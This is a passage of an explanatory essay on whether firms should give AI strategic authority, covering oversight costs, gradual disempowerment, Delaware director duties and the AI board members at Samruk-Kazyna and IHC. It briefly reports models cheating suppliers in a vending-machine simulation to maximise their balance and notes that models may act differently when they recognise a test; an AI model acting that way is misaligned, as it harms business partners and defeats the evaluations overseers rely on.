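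Another objection is that no firm can fully specify its goals. When a board tells a new chief executive to grow the business, it trusts her to know that this doesn't include bribing officials. An AI can also fill in such gaps, but the models that cheated suppliers in the vending-machine simulation had been told that only their bank balance counted, and they took that literally. A board can, however, put the same dilemma to an AI 50 times in different words, which it could never do with a human candidate. Such tests would reveal some bad habits in advance but miss others, because strategic decisions raise dilemmas that nobody thought to test and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

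The objection that errors appear too late is harder to answer. Human strategists have the same problem, but a firm that hires one can at least consider a career of several decades. Developers replace their models within months, and one model's record may be a poor guide to how its successor will perform. The firm can shorten the wait by having the AI predict early signs of success. If the AI predicts that a move to full service will raise the average sale from $30 to $33 in ten pilot shops within six months, and it doesn't, the board can stop before it converts the other 190. But pilots can't show how rivals will respond to the full change, and they don't help with a choice that the firm can make only once.

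The people affected by these decisions also haven't consented to an AI making them. Workers and customers rarely consent to a human executive's strategy either, but their lack of consent does raise the question of who should approve a handover. The sole owner of a shop can risk her own money on an AI's plan, but the directors of a listed company are risking other people's. In Germany's largest companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. A handover there would take away some of the employees' say unless their representatives kept the power to choose and remove the system. Guaranteed wages, like those at Andon Market, protect workers from some of the consequences but don't give them a vote.

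The last objection is that authority is hard to recover. Switching off an AI doesn't bring back the planners who left or the managers who knew how to question a forecast, though the AI itself is easier to remove than a human chief executive in that it has no allies on the board and no severance pay. A firm can preserve some of that ability by having its executives write one major plan each year before they see the AI's. This takes time and may produce a worse plan, and the exercise is easiest to cut when the AI is doing well.

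A firm may discover that the AI's strategy was wrong only after losing the people who could have written another. This risk is a better reason to withhold final authority from AI than any claim that people are naturally better at strategy, and it would apply even if AI made better decisions on average. Executives could still give AI authority over one product line or a few shops, where the firm could survive a mistake and would still have other people doing similar work.

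### Whether competition forces a handover

Competition may force a firm to give AI strategic authority even if it would rather keep its executives in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI comes to make faster and better decisions about investment and supply, firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to firms that don't.

Suppose two rival chains each earn $10 million a year while their executives spend three months checking every AI plan. If one chain stops checking and moves first, it earns $13 million and the other earns $6 million. If both stop, neither has a lead, and unchecked mistakes reduce their profits to $8 million each. Each chain earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, but if both stop, each earns $2 million a year less than if both had kept checking.

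The outcome depends on how much the checks save. If unchecked mistakes cost each chain another $4 million, the one that stops checking first earns only $9 million, and both do better if they keep checking. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to improve until checks cost more than they save. They also point out that firms can copy an AI system far faster than they can train a person, and that employing people brings taxes and labour rules that mostly don't apply to software.

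Kulveit and colleagues' larger argument is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and spending. If AI replaces most of that work, people lose wages, and with them much of their influence as workers and consumers. The economy could keep growing while fewer of its decisions reflected what people want. In the worst case, people might be unable to afford land or energy that AI systems could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment because it could happen without a sudden takeover or any plan by the AI.

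Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the argument leaves out people's reactions. He accepts that the argument includes feedback, but says it includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, whereas people also organise, protest and pass laws. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Their response will depend on what they believe AI is doing to them as well as on what it does. History has therefore branched and reversed more often than a steady trend would suggest.

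Some evidence from retailing supports Altman's view that people want a responsible person in charge. Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks of a critical study, and New Jersey banned surveillance pricing for groceries. If Altman is right, customers and investors may also reward firms that keep such a person in charge.

But shoppers could see that they were paying different prices for the same eggs, while outsiders can't tell a board that approves whatever its software recommends from one that thinks for itself. People are less likely to organise against something they can't see. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate resistance, and argue that firms would use their growing wealth to counter it by influencing politics and public opinion. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and doesn't claim that resistance will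 make the transition safe.

Neither paper measures how much pressure firms face today. Most models still lost money in the simulated markets, so a firm that kept human control over its strategy in late 2026 probably gave up little profit. If that changes, a firm acting alone may have little choice but to delegate strategy to AI, and limits on delegation would have to come from rules that also apply to its rivals.

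### What Delaware law allows

Company law already bars AI from the boards of most of the largest American companies. These companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose General Corporation Law requires every director to be a "natural person", which rules out other companies as well as AI. Under the same law, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. A company's charter can give some of the board's powers to others, but the statute refers to them as a "person or persons".

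The phrase "under the direction of" leaves a lot of room for delegation. Directors don't run the company day to day, and the phrase doesn't stop them from letting software set prices or draft a strategy. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), Delaware's Supreme Court accepted that a board can give a chief executive wide powers, but recognised that directors can't formally give up their own duties. A resolution to adopt whatever strategy an AI produces would be hard to defend under that principle, but it would be much harder to challenge a board that considered each AI plan before approving it, even if it approved them all.

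No equally explicit rule requires a chief executive to be human. But Delaware's courts hold that officers owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and an AI cannot owe them because it has no legal personality. A firm could call its software the chief executive, but courts would probably hold responsible the people who put it in charge.

Directors also have to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk. Directors who approved a merger after reading an AI's one-page summary could face a similar claim. Companies can now protect directors from paying damages for such carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or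 carefully chosen experts. That protection probably covers relying on an officer's report that draws on AI, but it is less clear that it covers a director who simply asks a chatbot.

After the decision, the board has a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. After a listeria outbreak linked to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell killed three people, the court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) allowed a case against the company's directors to go ahead because the board had no process for monitoring food safety. A retailer's board that let AI control something equally central to the business would be wise to get regular reports on the AI's failures. However, a breach is hard for shareholders to prove, and a board can fulfil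 the duty while understanding little of how the AI reaches its decisions.

The Astana International Financial Centre, a zone in Kazakhstan with its own company law, allows a legal entity to serve as a director, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025). A company there might appoint another company whose staff follow an AI's every recommendation. The AI would still not legally be a director, but individual directors could be less involved than Delaware would permit.

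### The AI member of Samruk-Kazyna's board

Outside that zone, Kazakhstan's ordinary company law also requires directors to be natural persons. But the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent member of its board "with voting rights". Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) says that SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan) says that SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and that the board discussed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year at SKAI's first meeting.

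Later documents describe a more modest role for SKAI. The fund's report for 2025, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI as one of eight board members but not as one of the four independent directors. A draft Hong Kong listing document for one of the fund's companies, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis".

If SKAI's vote does count, it rarely affects the outcome. When all seven human members vote, SKAI can at most turn a 4–3 majority into a tie. The board makes large decisions, including some on bond issues and the purchase or sale of big shareholdings. But Kazakhstan's government, the fund's only shareholder, approves the development strategy, appoints the board and can dismiss members early. The prime minister chairs the board. Samruk-Kazyna reports that the board considered 79 matters at 21 meetings in 2025, but it doesn't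 report how SKAI voted on any of them.

Ospanov, a lawyer, doubts that SKAI's vote is legally safe. A director in Kazakhstan can't delegate the role, yet SKAI depends on people to upload its documents and perhaps to sign its ballot when the board votes by post. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards the minimum number of votes needed for a valid decision. A shareholder harmed by a decision could challenge it on these grounds, although the government is unlikely to sue over its own appointment. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in.

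### Abu Dhabi's AI observer

In 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment group in Abu Dhabi, instead created a board seat for an "AI Observer" called Aiden Insight, developed by the technology company G42. Ospanov describes Aiden as following the board's discussions live, identifying themes, supplying data and proposing solutions. An observer attends meetings but is not a director and normally has no vote, so IHC's human directors keep all formal authority.

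Aiden could still have more influence than SKAI, because an observer that supplies the figures and suggests the options can affect every item on the agenda, while one vote in eight seldom changes a result. To measure Aiden's influence, IHC could ask its directors to write down what they would do before they hear from it, then count how often they change their minds.
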